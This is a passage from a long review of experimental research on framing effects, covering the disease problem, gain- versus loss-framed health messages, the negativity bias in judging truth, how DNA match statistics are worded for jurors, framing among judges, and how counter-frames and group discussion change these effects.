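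The philosophers' framing effect was not significantly larger than the other academics' (p = 0.41). The study was large enough to rule out a strong protective effect of philosophical training, but not a slight one. Converted to ordinary odds ratios, the reported confidence interval implies that the philosophers' framing effect was between about 0.75 and 2 times as large as the other academics'.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tried to reduce the framing effect by telling a random half of participants to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case". These participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading each scenario before they could answer. They spent a median of 77 seconds on the first framing problem, compared with 45 seconds for the other participants, but the framing effect was no smaller. The instructions almost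 revealed the purpose of the experiment, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that careful thought removes framing effects. But half a minute of extra thought is not much, and nobody had to write out the other description.

Of the philosophers, 62% said they were already familiar with framing effects and loss aversion, 26% said they had held a stable opinion on the issues before the experiment, and 13% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller effects. The evidence about the experts is much weaker than the evidence about philosophers in general, because there were only about 65 of them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman calculated that these comparisons could reliably detect a difference only if the odds ratio in one subgroup was roughly three to five times that in the other. A moderate benefit of expertise could easily have gone undetected.

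Participants' answers to the second problem in each pair moved towards the choice they would have made under the opposite wording, as if they were trying to be consistent with their first answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite this as evidence against Mandel's "at least" explanation. The wording was the same whether a problem came first or second, so on his account the framing effect should have been about the same size in both positions. Philosophers who knew the disease problem should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact, yet the framing effect was no smaller among them.

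Experts other than philosophers have also failed to do better than novices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects on the disease problem than college students did.

A later study found a possible exception involving the kind of wording that Petrinovich and O'Neill used. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a preregistered experiment in which expert moral philosophers and laypeople responded to five scenarios, each designed to produce a different bias. The scenario based on the disease problem had the largest effect of the five and significantly influenced the philosophers too. In another scenario, a man on a pier can make loud noises to divert a shark from five swimmers towards a single fisherman. Participants rated whether he should do so, "which will result in"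 either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, depending on the wording. This difference in wording significantly affected the laypeople but not the philosophers.

Horvath and Wiegmann regard this as a real advantage for the philosophers, but significance in only one group does not establish a difference between the groups, as with Mandel's "exactly" experiment. Across all five scenarios, the difference between philosophers and laypeople was not significant. In the comments under their article, one of them acknowledged that they had not corrected for testing several effects, that the shark result would not survive such a correction, and that "one might be sceptical" about it. He still expected it to replicate, partly because the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues suggests that the effect in laypeople is real. But the meta-analysis is weak support for a result about "saved"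 and "killed" in a trolley-style case, since about 85% of its effect sizes come from the disease problem and its variations.

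## Persuasive messages worded as gains or losses

A leaflet can tell women that regular mammograms increase their chances of finding breast cancer early, or that going without mammograms reduces those chances. Wording the same recommendation as a gain or as a loss is called goal framing. The example comes from *The Relative Persuasiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Detection* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009), one of several meta-analyses by the same researchers. Goal framing is closer to rewording an argument than the disease problem or the beef label is, and its average effect is much smaller than theirs.

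### When the two messages are equivalent

A gain-framed leaflet says that having regular mammograms raises a woman's chance of early detection, and a loss-framed leaflet says that going without them lowers it. These are the same claim if each change is measured against the other course of action. But a woman who already has a mammogram every year might take her present habits as the baseline, and then only the loss-framed leaflet describes a change.

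Some pairs aren't equivalent under any reading. "If you exercise, you will stay healthy" makes no claim about people who don't exercise, so it is not the same as "if you don't exercise, you will not stay healthy", although many listeners will infer one from the other. Other pairs switch to a different outcome. O'Keefe and Jensen use the term "kernel state" for the basic outcome that a message mentions, and a message can mention a desirable or an undesirable one under either frame:

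| | Desirable outcome | Undesirable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | Skin exams raise your chances of healthy skin | Skin exams lower your risk of skin cancer |
| Loss wording | Skipping exams lowers your chances of healthy skin | Skipping exams raises your risk of skin cancer |

Only messages in the same column can be equivalent, because skin can be unhealthy without being cancerous. The sample messages in *A theory-based and data-driven approach to promoting physical activity through message-based interventions* include one that promises good health to people who exercise and another that warns that long hours of sitting reduce lung capacity. An experiment comparing these two would test different facts as well as different wordings.

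In the 2009 meta-analysis, only nine of the 53 message pairs kept to the same kind of outcome in both messages, either all desirable or all undesirable. Most of the rest mixed the two kinds, and for 14 pairs the published reports gave too little detail to tell. Researchers have therefore tested goal framing rather loosely, but this doesn't seem to hide a large effect. The nine cleaner pairs have an average correlation of about −0.07, weighted by sample size, where a negative sign means that the loss wording was more persuasive.

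### The prediction about detection and prevention

In 1997, the psychologists Alexander Rothman and Peter Salovey used prospect theory to predict when gain or loss wording would be more persuasive. As Rothman (2007) restates the idea, loss wording should work better for behaviors that feel risky because they may reveal a disease, such as having a mammogram. Gain wording should work better for behaviors without that risk, such as using sunscreen or flossing. The reasoning follows the disease problem, in which people accept more risk when outcomes are described as losses.

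The prediction became popular enough to appear in several handbooks of health communication. Van 't Riet, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Does perceived risk influence the effects of message framing?*, reviewed the research and concluded that the hypothesis has "severe theoretical flaws" and that the evidence for it is weak and inconsistent. In their view, researchers left out some key aspects of prospect theory when they applied it to health messages.

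Prospect theory can support several incompatible predictions, depending on what one counts as the risk. In the disease problem, the risky option is the one with the more variable outcome. For a woman's health, that option is skipping the mammogram, so loss wording should make her more willing to skip it. The opposite prediction, that loss wording encourages screening, works only if the outcome that matters is the news she gets on the day of the test. If loss aversion makes losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains, the loss message should be stronger for both flossing and mammograms.

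### What the meta-analyses found

Most of these meta-analyses report the correlation r between wording and persuasion, which is positive when the gain wording did better. An r of 0.03 is equivalent to a d of about 0.06. If half of all listeners follow the advice, an r of 0.03 means that about 51.5% follow it under one wording and 48.5% under the other.

| Meta-analysis | Recommended behaviour | Studies | Average r |
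|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe and Jensen, 2006 | Detection | 34 | −0.03, not significant |
| O'Keefe and Jensen, 2007 | Prevention | 93 | 0.03 |
| O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009 | Detection | 53 | −0.04 |

Both averages match the direction that Rothman and Salovey predicted, but each seems to depend on a single kind of behaviour. In the 2009 analysis (9,145 participants), loss wording had a significant advantage in messages about breast cancer, but not in messages about skin cancer, other cancers, dental problems or other diseases, or in all of these combined. In the 2007 analysis (21,656 participants), the small advantage for gain wording appears to come from messages about dental hygiene. Messages about safer sex, skin cancer prevention and diet showed no significant difference.

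The most favourable evidence for gain wording comes from Gallagher and Updegraff (2012), in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*. They pooled 189 effect sizes from 94 studies and analysed behaviour separately from attitudes and intentions. Gain messages promoted preventive behaviour better than loss messages did (r = 0.083, later corrected to 0.075, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.13). They found no effect on attitudes or intentions, and none in studies of detection.

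This combination is odd, since one would expect a message to change people's behaviour by changing their intentions. The analysis also included only published, peer-reviewed studies, whereas O'Keefe and Jensen searched for dissertations too, so publication bias may explain part of the difference. Even if the result is right, the effect is only about d = 0.15.

Reviews of particular topics have mostly found no significant difference between gain and loss wording. *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) covers 32 comparisons with 11,814 participants and reports no significant difference, regardless of the vaccine or how the messages phrased the outcomes. Forty comparisons in charity advertising had an average effect of r = 0.002. *Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* (2024) reviews 19 studies and reports a weak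 advantage for loss wording that was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Cancer screening may be an exception. According to *The effect of promotional health message framing on the perceived benefit*, a review by Ainiwaer and colleagues found that loss messages improve cancer detection behaviour, though the effect weakens over time.

The newest meta-analysis, *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), pooled ten randomized trials with 1,355 physically inactive adults. Gain wording had no significant advantage for intentions (d = 0.10, 95% CI −0.12 to 0.33) or behaviour (d = 0.15, 95% CI −0.04 to 0.34). Only three trials measured attitudes, and their results conflicted too much for the average to be meaningful.

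Jiang and colleagues' estimate for behaviour is the same as Gallagher and Updegraff's, whose corrected r of 0.075 converts to a d of 0.15. The later estimate missed significance because it rests on far fewer people. Jiang and colleagues treat the two results as different and suggest that inactive people may be harder to persuade. They also found a larger advantage for gain wording among adults under 60 (d = 0.38). However, they looked at several subgroups and rated the certainty of their evidence on behaviour as low, so that figure should be tested in a new trial before anyone relies on it.

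### COVID-19 messages in 84 countries

Dorison, Coles and colleagues (2022) report the largest single experiment in *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety with little-to-no concomitant benefits*. They recruited 15,929 people in 84 countries through the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run studies together. Participants took part in 48 languages between April and September 2020.

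All participants read the same four recommendations: stay at home, avoid unnecessary shops, wear a mask in public and isolate after exposure to the virus. The message above them was worded as either a gain or a loss. One gain message read, "If you practice these four steps, you can protect yourself and others." Its loss counterpart read, "If you do not practice these four steps, you can endanger yourself and others." Dorison and colleagues wrote three such pairs so that the results wouldn't depend on one phrasing, and randomly assigned each participant one of the six messages.

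The loss wording raised intentions to follow the advice by 0.03 points on a 7-point scale (d = 0.03, 95% CI −0.01 to 0.07). It had similarly tiny effects on support for two kinds of COVID-19 policy. The share of people who asked for more information was 1.2 percentage points lower after the loss messages, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis. It was significant in 80% of the team's alternative analyses, but was always below 4 percentage points.

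Anxiety was the exception, averaging 2.58 on a 5-point scale after the loss messages and 2.30 after the gain messages (d = 0.25, 95% CI 0.21 to 0.29). The difference was significant in all 162 alternative analyses. It was nearly one and a half times as large as the difference between people who had and had not been exposed to COVID-19. Participants therefore did respond to the wording, so inattention can't explain the null result for intentions. Although 27% failed to identify afterwards which message they had read, the results were similar without them.

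Ratings of intentions averaged 6.47 out of 7, which left little room for any message to raise them. But the wording also barely affected responses to the policy questions and the request for information, which did not have this problem. The paired messages were not strictly equivalent, since "endanger others" suggests blame in a way that "protect others" does not. This could have widened the gap in answers, which makes the small differences more striking.

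Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) report in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* that the disease problem still produced its usual effect in spring 2020 among 88,181 people in 47 countries.

### Framing a choice and framing a reason

Kühberger likewise concludes from the whole literature that risky-choice framing is robust but that there is "considerable doubt" that goal framing effects exist. People in goal-framing studies don't choose between a sure option and a gamble, but this can't fully explain the difference, because attribute framing involves no gamble either and still has a pooled effect of 0.26.

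A better explanation depends on which side each wording supports. In the disease problem and on the beef label, one wording counts in favour of an option and the other against it, whereas both mammogram leaflets give reasons to have the mammogram. Rewording a reason can make it somewhat stronger or weaker, but it remains a reason for the same action. Gallagher and Updegraff make a related distinction in a note, saying that attribute framing presents a behaviour as good or bad, while goal framing assumes it is good. This explanation fits the pattern across the three types of framing, but that evidence is indirect. A direct test would keep the facts and audience the same and vary only whether the wording describes the options or the reasons for one of them.

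In a trial in India, telling mothers about tetanus risk increased childhood immunization equally whether the message was worded as a gain or a loss. *Behavioral interventions for vaccination uptake* reports that some mothers heard that a vaccinated child is less likely to get tetanus, others heard that an unvaccinated child is more likely to get it, and a control group heard neither. Children in the two informed groups were 1.7 times as likely as those in the control group to become fully immunized.

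That trial also counts against the idea that prior attitudes prevent framing from having an effect. The information changed what the mothers did, so they were open to persuasion, but the wording still made no difference. Prior attitudes may matter more for COVID-19, where most participants already intended to follow the advice. Dorison and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on a subject on which people have not yet formed opinions, such as new kinds of genetic testing.

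The average could also be near zero because loss wording persuades some people and puts others off, and there is some evidence for this. Of the 53 comparisons in O'Keefe and Jensen's 2009 analysis, 34 favoured loss wording, 18 favoured gain wording and one was even. The results differ by more than chance would explain. The published correlations imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.075, which would put about 95% of them between −0.19 and 0.11. Some effects therefore cancel out, but even those at the ends of that range are much weaker than the correlation of 0.29 that Many Labs found for the disease problem. In the 84-country experiment, the effect on intentions hardly varied between countries.

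Emotions might be one source of the cancellation. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?* (Nabi et al., 2020) pooled 25 comparisons with 5,772 participants. Gain messages produced more positive emotion (d = 0.31) and loss messages more negative emotion (d = 0.22), and each emotion was associated with greater persuasion by the wording that produced it. If both emotions aid persuasion about equally, the two kinds of message would differ little in effect. But the COVID-19 experiment clearly raised anxiety without a matching change in intentions, so stronger feelings do not reliably lead to persuasion. There is also little sign that loss messages provoke a backlash that cancels their benefits. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, a set of meta-analyses of studies from 2005 to 2024, found no significant difference in anger between gain and loss wording (r = −0.03),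 though only six comparisons measured it. Language that threatened people's freedom to choose did make them angrier (r = 0.21).

If a speaker arguing for one course of action switches from the benefits of taking it to the disadvantages of refusing it, the share of listeners who agree should therefore change by about 3 or 4 percentage points on average, in a direction that is hard to predict. A speaker who can choose how to describe the options, as in the disease problem, can expect a gap of 20 to 30 points between the two wordings.

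## Judgments of truth and of evidence in court

Most of the experiments so far asked people what they would choose, how much they liked something, or whether they would follow advice. Someone judging an argument also has to decide whether its claims are true. *Sad, thus true* (Hilbig, 2009) reported three experiments in which people judged the truth of statistics worded negatively or positively, such as "20% of marriages end in divorce within ten years" or "80% of marriages last ten years or longer". People were more inclined to believe the negative versions.

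According to Pacific Standard's *Sad But True*, Hilbig used two online surveys and a questionnaire, with answers on a four-point scale. *Less Than I Expected and oh so True?* (Jaffé and Greifeneder, 2019) gives his effect sizes as d = 0.60 to 0.82.

This negativity bias runs in the opposite direction from attribute framing, in which positive wording makes people like a thing more. A doctor who quotes a survival rate rather than a mortality rate may make an operation more attractive but the figure less believable.

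### Political statements

Koch, Peter and Obermaier (2013), in *Optimisten glaubt man nicht* ("Nobody believes optimists"), found the same bias with political statements. In three more experiments, Koch and Peter (2017) found that positive wording made people less likely to believe a political message and lowered their trust in the politician behind it. This loss of trust could make people doubt the politician's other claims too.

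The largest test is a Swedish study, *Trusting the Facts* (Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues, 2022), in which 2,726 people gave 39,811 ratings of true statements about climate change, vaccination and immigration. There were 15 statements, each with a positive and a negative version, and each person saw a random mixture of the two. For example, people read either that about 25% of the world's animal and plant species are under threat of extinction or that about 75% are under no threat. They rated the positive versions less credible, by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.6 points on the original 7-point scale. The standardized coefficient implies a d of about 0.38.

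The gap depended heavily on people's existing opinions. It was 0.19 among those whose opinions fitted the negative wording (the 10th percentile on the opinion scale) and 0.02 among those whose opinions fitted the positive wording (the 90th percentile). Participants had answered the opinion questions just before the experiment, which may have made those opinions matter more than usual.

### When the bias does not appear

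Jaffé and Greifeneder set out to use the bias. They wrote positive and negative versions of eight new statements about the health and well-being of German-speaking women, and 182 students judged each statement true or false. The students believed the *positive* versions slightly more often (d = 0.33, p = 0.023).

To find out why, the researchers asked other students to guess the percentages. They then set the negative figures about 13.5 points below the average guess and changed the positive figures to match. For example, the students had guessed that about 23% of these women die of cardiovascular disease, so the new statement said either that 10% die of it or that 90% do not. With the new figures, the usual bias returned (d = 0.61).

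Jaffé and Greifeneder (2020), in *Negative Is True Here and Now*, reused Hilbig's statements and found a clear bias overall, though 4 of the 10 statements about Germany did not show it. They then ran a larger study with 56 new statements and found no overall bias. A journal had accepted the plan for this study before they collected any data. The table shows how often people judged the statements true.

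| Statements | Participants | Negative wording | Positive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 about women, real percentages | 182 | 50% | 56% |
| 8 about women, altered percentages | 114 | 55% | 43% |
| 20 from Hilbig | 58 | 56% | 44% |
| 56 new ones, registered study | 134 | 61% | 62% |

The test statistic in the registered study implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to 2 points for the gap. For the statements used in that study, this rules out a gap close to the 12 points found with Hilbig's statements.

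The d values in this research look too large beside those for the disease problem because they come from each person's average over several statements, and averages vary less between people than single answers do. The 12-point gap with Hilbig's statements is a d of about 1.1 when calculated from the averages, but about 0.27 when calculated from the percentages with the log-odds formula. Even in the experiments that found the bias, it is about half as large in percentage points as the framing effect in the disease problem.

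### Possible reasons for the bias

One possible reason the bias disappeared with the 56 new statements is that people had been favouring small percentages rather than bad news. In Hilbig's examples the negative version has the smaller percentage (20% divorced, 80% still married), as it did in 9 of the 10 statements in one of Jaffé and Greifeneder's follow-up studies. The Swedish example about species also pairs a small negative number with a large positive one. In the 56 new statements, the negative percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100. A preference for small percentages would make sense if people read "20%" as "at least 20%", as some people do with the numbers in the disease problem, since a low minimum is easier to accept than a high one.

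Another experiment by Jaffé and Greifeneder only partly supports this. They set the percentages in both positively and negatively worded statements either above or below what people expected. People believed negative statements more often when the percentage was lower than expected (57%) than when it was higher (45%), but they believed positive statements about equally often in both cases (54% and 55%).

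Jaffé and Greifeneder suggest instead that people want to believe good news, and so accept a divorce rate that is lower than they expected. This explains why they might believe a low figure for something bad, but not why the wording matters. "90% do not die of cardiovascular disease" is the same good news as "10% die of it", but people believed the second kind of statement more.

Hilbig's original explanation was that negative information attracts more attention and more thorough thought. In later work he used response times to argue that supporting evidence comes to mind faster for negative statements. He also fitted a model that separates knowledge from guessing. In a simple model of this kind, a person knows the answer with probability K and otherwise guesses "true" with probability g, so that

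P("true" | statement is true) = K + (1 − K)g

P("true" | statement is false) = (1 − K)g

Suppose people know whether a statement is true 20% of the time (K = 0.2) and otherwise guess "true" half the time (g = 0.5). They then accept 60% of true statements and 40% of false ones. If negative wording helped them remember facts and raised K to 0.3, they would accept 65% of true statements and 35% of false ones. If it raised g to 0.6 instead, they would accept 68% and 48%. Hilbig concluded that the wording affects guessing, which means that negative wording makes people more willing to say "true" without making them better at telling true statements from false ones.

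Koch and Peter favour the explanation that people learn from experience to treat positive wording as a sign that someone is trying to persuade them. News reports are mostly negative, whereas advertisers and politicians describe their own products and programmes positively. Their explanation resembles information leakage. When people in one of Koch and Peter's experiments guessed where statements had come from, they more often attributed positive versions to a political speech and negative versions to a news report.

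Lindgren and colleagues tested this idea. If negative wording is believable because it sounds like news, it should matter less when people already know that a statement comes from the news. Telling them so reduced the gap only from 0.11 to 0.10, and the reduction was no larger among people who trusted the media. This counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because the label "news media" was vague and nobody read a statement attributed to a politician.

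Grammar may also contribute. *Negative or Negated, Thus True?*, a set of five studies, separated bad content ("dissatisfied") from grammatical negation ("not satisfied") and found that negation was the more consistent cause. A negated statement leaves more possibilities open. Someone who is "not satisfied" may be unhappy or merely indifferent, whereas "dissatisfied" covers only the unhappy. If this explains the result, part of the effect comes from wordings that are not strictly equivalent. Negation can't explain everything, since in the Swedish example about species the positive version contains the "no".

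Psychological distance is a weaker candidate. The participants in the registered study all lived in Germany. Half read statements about Germany, and half read the same statements about Ireland. Negative wording did slightly better than positive wording for Germany (65% against 62%, not significant) and worse for Ireland (58% against 62%). The effect of wording differed significantly between the countries (p = 0.028), but this may be because Germans think well of Ireland.

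None of these explanations covers all the results. The replications best support the conclusion that the effect of wording on belief depends on the statement, so a result from a few statements may not apply to others.

### DNA match statistics

In court, the same statistic can support either side. Suppose a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, and 0.1% of people would match by coincidence. A prosecutor can say that the suspect had only a 0.1% chance of matching if he was not the source. A defence lawyer can say that 1 in every 1,000 people would match, or about 1,000 people in a city of a million.

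Jonathan Koehler, then at the University of Texas, tested this contrast on mock jurors and published papers on it in 2001. Times Higher Education reports that 56% of those who read the probability version thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10% of those who read the frequency version. This 46-point gap corresponds to a d of about 1.3, slightly larger than in the original disease problem. According to Newswise's *Conviction or Acquittal?* (1998), jurors find the evidence irrefutable or unpersuasive depending on how the lawyer presents it.

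The newspaper's figures probably contain a reporting error. The newspaper gives the probabilities as 0.1% or 0.01% and the frequencies as one in 1,000 and one in a billion, but 0.01% is one in 10,000. If the figures are correct, some jurors in the frequency group had far stronger evidence and still found it less convincing.

The experiment also changed two things at once. One group read a percentage about this suspect, and the other read a frequency that drew attention to other people who might match. The result therefore does not show that replacing "0.1%" with "1 in 1,000" would be enough to change jurors' judgments. The change of focus could account for most of the effect, because it reminds jurors that other people might match, which they might overlook. When the world had 5.5 billion people, even a profile that occurs in only one person in a billion had about a 99.6% chance of being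 shared by someone else.

Neither group was necessarily wrong. If the true source would certainly match and the laboratory made no mistake, the match multiplies the odds that the suspect is the source:

odds after the match = odds before the match × 1/0.001

Without any other evidence, the odds that a suspect picked from a million people is the source start at about 1 to a million and rise to about 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.1%. If other evidence had already made him 10% likely to be the source, the odds go from 1 to 9 up to about 111 to 1, a probability of 99%. The correct answer depends on the rest of the case but is the same under both wordings, so the wording should not have changed the jurors' judgments as much as it did.

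In an earlier study, *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) gave undergraduates the frequency of a matching characteristic either as a conditional probability or as a percentage. The conditional probability led to more errors in the prosecution's favour. The typical error, which they call the prosecutor's fallacy, is to conclude from a 2% chance of a coincidental match that the suspect is 98% likely to be guilty. The defence attorney's fallacy is to dismiss the match as worthless because many other people share the characteristic.

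*Statistics in the Jury Box* reviews the main experiments on DNA statistics and finds that mock jurors, students and legal professionals generally weighed a DNA match differently than probability theory prescribes. Arthurs's thesis on forensic testimony lists several later studies of how experts express such evidence and notes that there is no uniform way of presenting it to jurors. Results from more than one research group thus support the general finding that presentation matters. But Koehler's 46-point gap could still shrink in replications, as the original gap in the disease problem did.

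### Sitting judges

Judges might be less open to framing than jurors because they weigh evidence for a living. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including framing effects, according to the legal news site Above the Law. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) describes the framing problem as a copyright dispute over $200,000, in which the plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning and each side would pay $50,000 in legal fees if the case went to trial. Some judges advised a plaintiff who could accept a $60,000 settlement, and others advised a defendant who could settle by paying $140,000.

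| | Settles | Wins at trial | Loses at trial | Average at trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | +$60,000 | +$150,000 | −$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Defendant | −$140,000 | −$50,000 | −$250,000 | −$150,000 |

Settling was $10,000 better than the average trial outcome for both the plaintiff and the defendant. The judges were more inclined to recommend settling to the plaintiff than to the defendant, as prospect theory predicts, but the difference was smaller than among other people who had reviewed similar problems.

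The defendant's figures are the plaintiff's minus $200,000, so the two sides face the same gamble from different starting points. The comparison is a good test of whether reference points matter, but it isn't equivalence framing, because the judges were advising different people in different positions. A defendant might refuse a settlement for good reasons that don't apply to a plaintiff, such as wanting to discourage further lawsuits.

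In a later study of 38 administrative law judges in New York City, 47% thought it unfair to charge tenants $50 extra for paying rent by credit card, and 5% thought it unfair to offer a $50 discount for cash. The two schemes cost tenants the same only if the rent before the discount is $50 higher than the rent before the surcharge.

The 2018 article adds eight experiments with 1,186 judges in total. Each judge read one of two versions of a hypothetical case. The table gives the results of six of the experiments.

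| Decision | Gain version | Loss version | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay was unfair | 0% (5% rise, 12% inflation) | 45% (7% cut, no inflation) | < 0.001 |
| Cancel a mistaken sale | 41% (seller charged too little) | 82% (buyer paid too much) | 0.007 |
| Employer discriminated by age | 14% (did not hire) | 30% (dismissed) | 0.04 |
| Agency could cancel water rights | 87% (option to buy) | 76% (already bought) | 0.04 |
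| Average damages for a broken contract | $10,400 (broken for more profit) | $8,000 (broken to avoid a loss) | 0.06 |
| Median damages for blindness | $1.5 million (sight not restored) | $2.5 million (sight lost) | < 0.05 |

Rachlinski and Wistrich report that the judges responded differently to gains and losses in all eight experiments. One of the other two turned the disease problem into a lawsuit over a drug company's choice between two vaccines.

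The salary case comes closest to equivalence framing among the six in the table. A 5% rise with 12% inflation reduces purchasing power by about 6%, nearly the same as a 7% cut. But only 20 judges read each version, so the true gap could be much smaller than 45 points. In most of the other cases, the two versions differ in their facts. Losing a job disrupts a person's life in a way that failing to get one may not, and a man who has been blind for years has had time to adapt. Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge several such differences. In the mistaken sale case, for example, judges might have suspected the seller of fraud when the buyer overpaid, although the facts stated that both sides were mistaken.

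Four of the six p-values also lie between 0.04 and 0.06, so the weaker results could easily fail to replicate in a new sample. The result for the case of the mistaken sale has some support from a separate study, which found a similar result among arbitrators.

Judicial experience is still unlikely to remove the influence of gain and loss framing, because the results consistently point in the same direction. Training in philosophy likewise did not protect people from framing effects in the disease problem. In a blog post about the article, Rachlinski and Wistrich recommend that judges "imagine the opposite" by asking whether they would decide differently if the parties' positions were reversed, but they suspect that framing would still influence decisions.

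### How strong the evidence is

These experiments are closer to judging an argument than the disease problem is, but their results are less dependable. Researchers can predict the direction and rough size of the effect in a new experiment on the disease problem, but even the direction is uncertain for a new pair of statistical statements, despite the clear average in the Swedish survey. The DNA effect may be large, but nobody knows how large it would be if the two versions differed only in how they expressed the number. There is good reason to expect professional judges to be somewhat sensitive to gains and losses, but little direct evidence on whether they respond differently to two descriptions of identical facts.

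Unlike most courts, the experiments also had no opposing lawyer to tell the mock jurors that a 0.1% chance of a coincidental match means about 1,000 matching people in a city of a million.

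## Framing when the listener hears both sides

When one side says that a programme will save 200 of 600 people, the other can reply that 400 will die. Once the listener has heard both descriptions, neither speaker should gain from the choice of words. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) are similarly optimistic in their review of framing research. They consider framing powerful, but not inevitable in its effects, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others.

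The best-known test of this idea is James Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (American Political Science Review, 2004). Druckman gave participants equivalence-framing problems, including the disease problem, and varied what happened before they answered. Some read one wording and answered straight away, as in most framing experiments. Others also read a counter-frame, which is the same problem in the opposite wording, before answering. The rest discussed the problem in small groups whose members had read either the same wording or different ones.

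People who read a single wording showed the usual framing effects. Counter-frames and discussion among people who had read different wordings greatly reduced these effects and often eliminated them. Discussion among people who had all read the same wording reduced them less reliably, and the effect persisted mainly among participants without relevant expertise. The result for experts fits poorly with other research. *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) cites eight studies in which experts were as susceptible to framing as novices. Training in philosophy did not reduce the effect on the disease problem either.

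The counter-frame result is easy to over-interpret because, once everyone has read both wordings, the two groups differ only in which wording came first. If their answers match, the order made no difference, but one wording may still have had more influence than the other. Suppose 63% of people choose the sure programme after reading only "saved" and 37% after reading only "die". If 50% of each group choose it after reading both wordings, there is no gap between the groups and the wordings have cancelled out. There is also no gap if 37% of each group choose it, but then the "die" wording has had all the influence.

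The effect of presenting both wordings doesn't always fall between the effects of presenting each separately. In Gaines's pandemic experiment, people who read about both lives saved and deaths chose the certain option more often than people who read about either one alone.

### Competing frames in politics

Much more research covers political messages. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled 138 experiments. On average, framing had medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were also small in studies that presented participants with competing frames. They conclude that elites can influence citizens by framing issues, but only to a limited extent.

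The small effects under competition agree with Druckman's finding that a counter-frame weakens framing effects. However, the meta-analysis mixes equivalence framing with emphasis framing, where a competing frame can introduce a new consideration, such as public safety at a Ku Klux Klan rally, that may well moderate the listener's opinion. A listener who hears "400 will die" after "200 will be saved" has nothing new to weigh. The result for competing frames is therefore a poor guide to how much of an equivalence framing effect would remain after an opponent replied.

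The comparison is also between separate experiments, and those with competing frames may have used different issues or weaker messages. Amsalem and Zoizner describe them as more realistic, and realism alone could reduce the effect. An experiment that randomly assigns people to hear one frame or two, as Druckman's did, gives better evidence of the second frame's effect.

### Why the make-up of a group matters

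*Group diversity and decision quality* (2011) reports the closest independent test of Druckman's group result. People first read one of two wordings of a choice between a risky and a risk-free option and stated their own preference. They then considered the same problem, or a related one, in a group. When group members had read different wordings, their preferences converged and the framing effect fell to zero. When they had all read the same wording, their preferences became more extreme and the framing effect grew, an increase Druckman had not found.

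When everyone in a group discussion has read that a programme "saves 200", no one has a different description to offer. Group members also tend to prefer the same option at the start, so most of the reasons they hear will support what they already think. Psychologists call the resulting shift towards a more extreme position group polarization.

Some amplification would occur even if nobody persuaded anybody. Suppose groups of three decide by majority vote, and each member has a probability p of favouring the sure option. The probability that the group chooses it is

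p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each member has a 63% chance of choosing the sure option under the "saved" wording, the group chooses it 69% of the time. If that chance is 37% under the "die" wording, the group chooses it 31% of the time. The gap between the wordings grows from 26 points to 38 because voting amplifies whichever preference is more common. A panel of judges who have all heard the same wording may therefore be more susceptible to framing than a single judge.

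If some members of a group read "saved" and others read "die", requiring the group to agree on one choice removes the framing effect by design, because everyone ends up with the same answer. Private answers after the discussion are a better test of whether members have changed their minds. Even if those answers agree, they may not be the ones members would have given without any influence from the wording.

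### When one person answers both versions

Other experiments give both versions to the same person. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked 292 Princeton students to answer both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. They also changed the names of the programmes so that fewer students would recognize the problem.

Of the students, 28% changed their answer: about 21% switched in the direction that framing predicts and 7% in the opposite direction. People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to wording, as they do when they judge the same moral dilemma twice. If such changes are equally common in both directions, they account for about 14% of students (7% each way), and the wording accounts for the other 14%.

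This seems small beside the effect on the students' first answers. Of those who read "saved" first, 25% chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who read "die" first, a gap of 32 points. The second answers explain the discrepancy. Across both answers, the gap between the wordings equals the difference between the two groups of switchers, 21 − 7 = 14 points. With equal numbers of students in each order, it is also the average of the gap among first answers and the gap among second answers, x:

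(32 + x)/2 = 14, so x = −4

The wording therefore had almost no net effect on second answers, because the influence of the first version offset that of the second.

The same students answered two versions of a problem about two political candidates. The policies stayed the same, but a different candidate represented the status quo in each version. Between versions, 38% of students changed their answer, and only 57% of the changes were in the predicted direction. LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that this problem is not pure framing, since the status quo differs between the versions.

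Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave 89 students at Wichita State University both versions of the disease problem much closer together. Half the students saw the two versions on the same page and half on separate pages, which made no significant difference. Overall, 62% chose the sure option under the survival wording and 34% under the mortality wording, so at least 28% gave inconsistent answers. Subtracting the published counts for first answers from the totals gives the second answers.

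| Order of the versions | Chose the sure option in the first | Chose the sure option in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, then mortality | 76% | 40% |
| Mortality, then survival | 27% | 48% |

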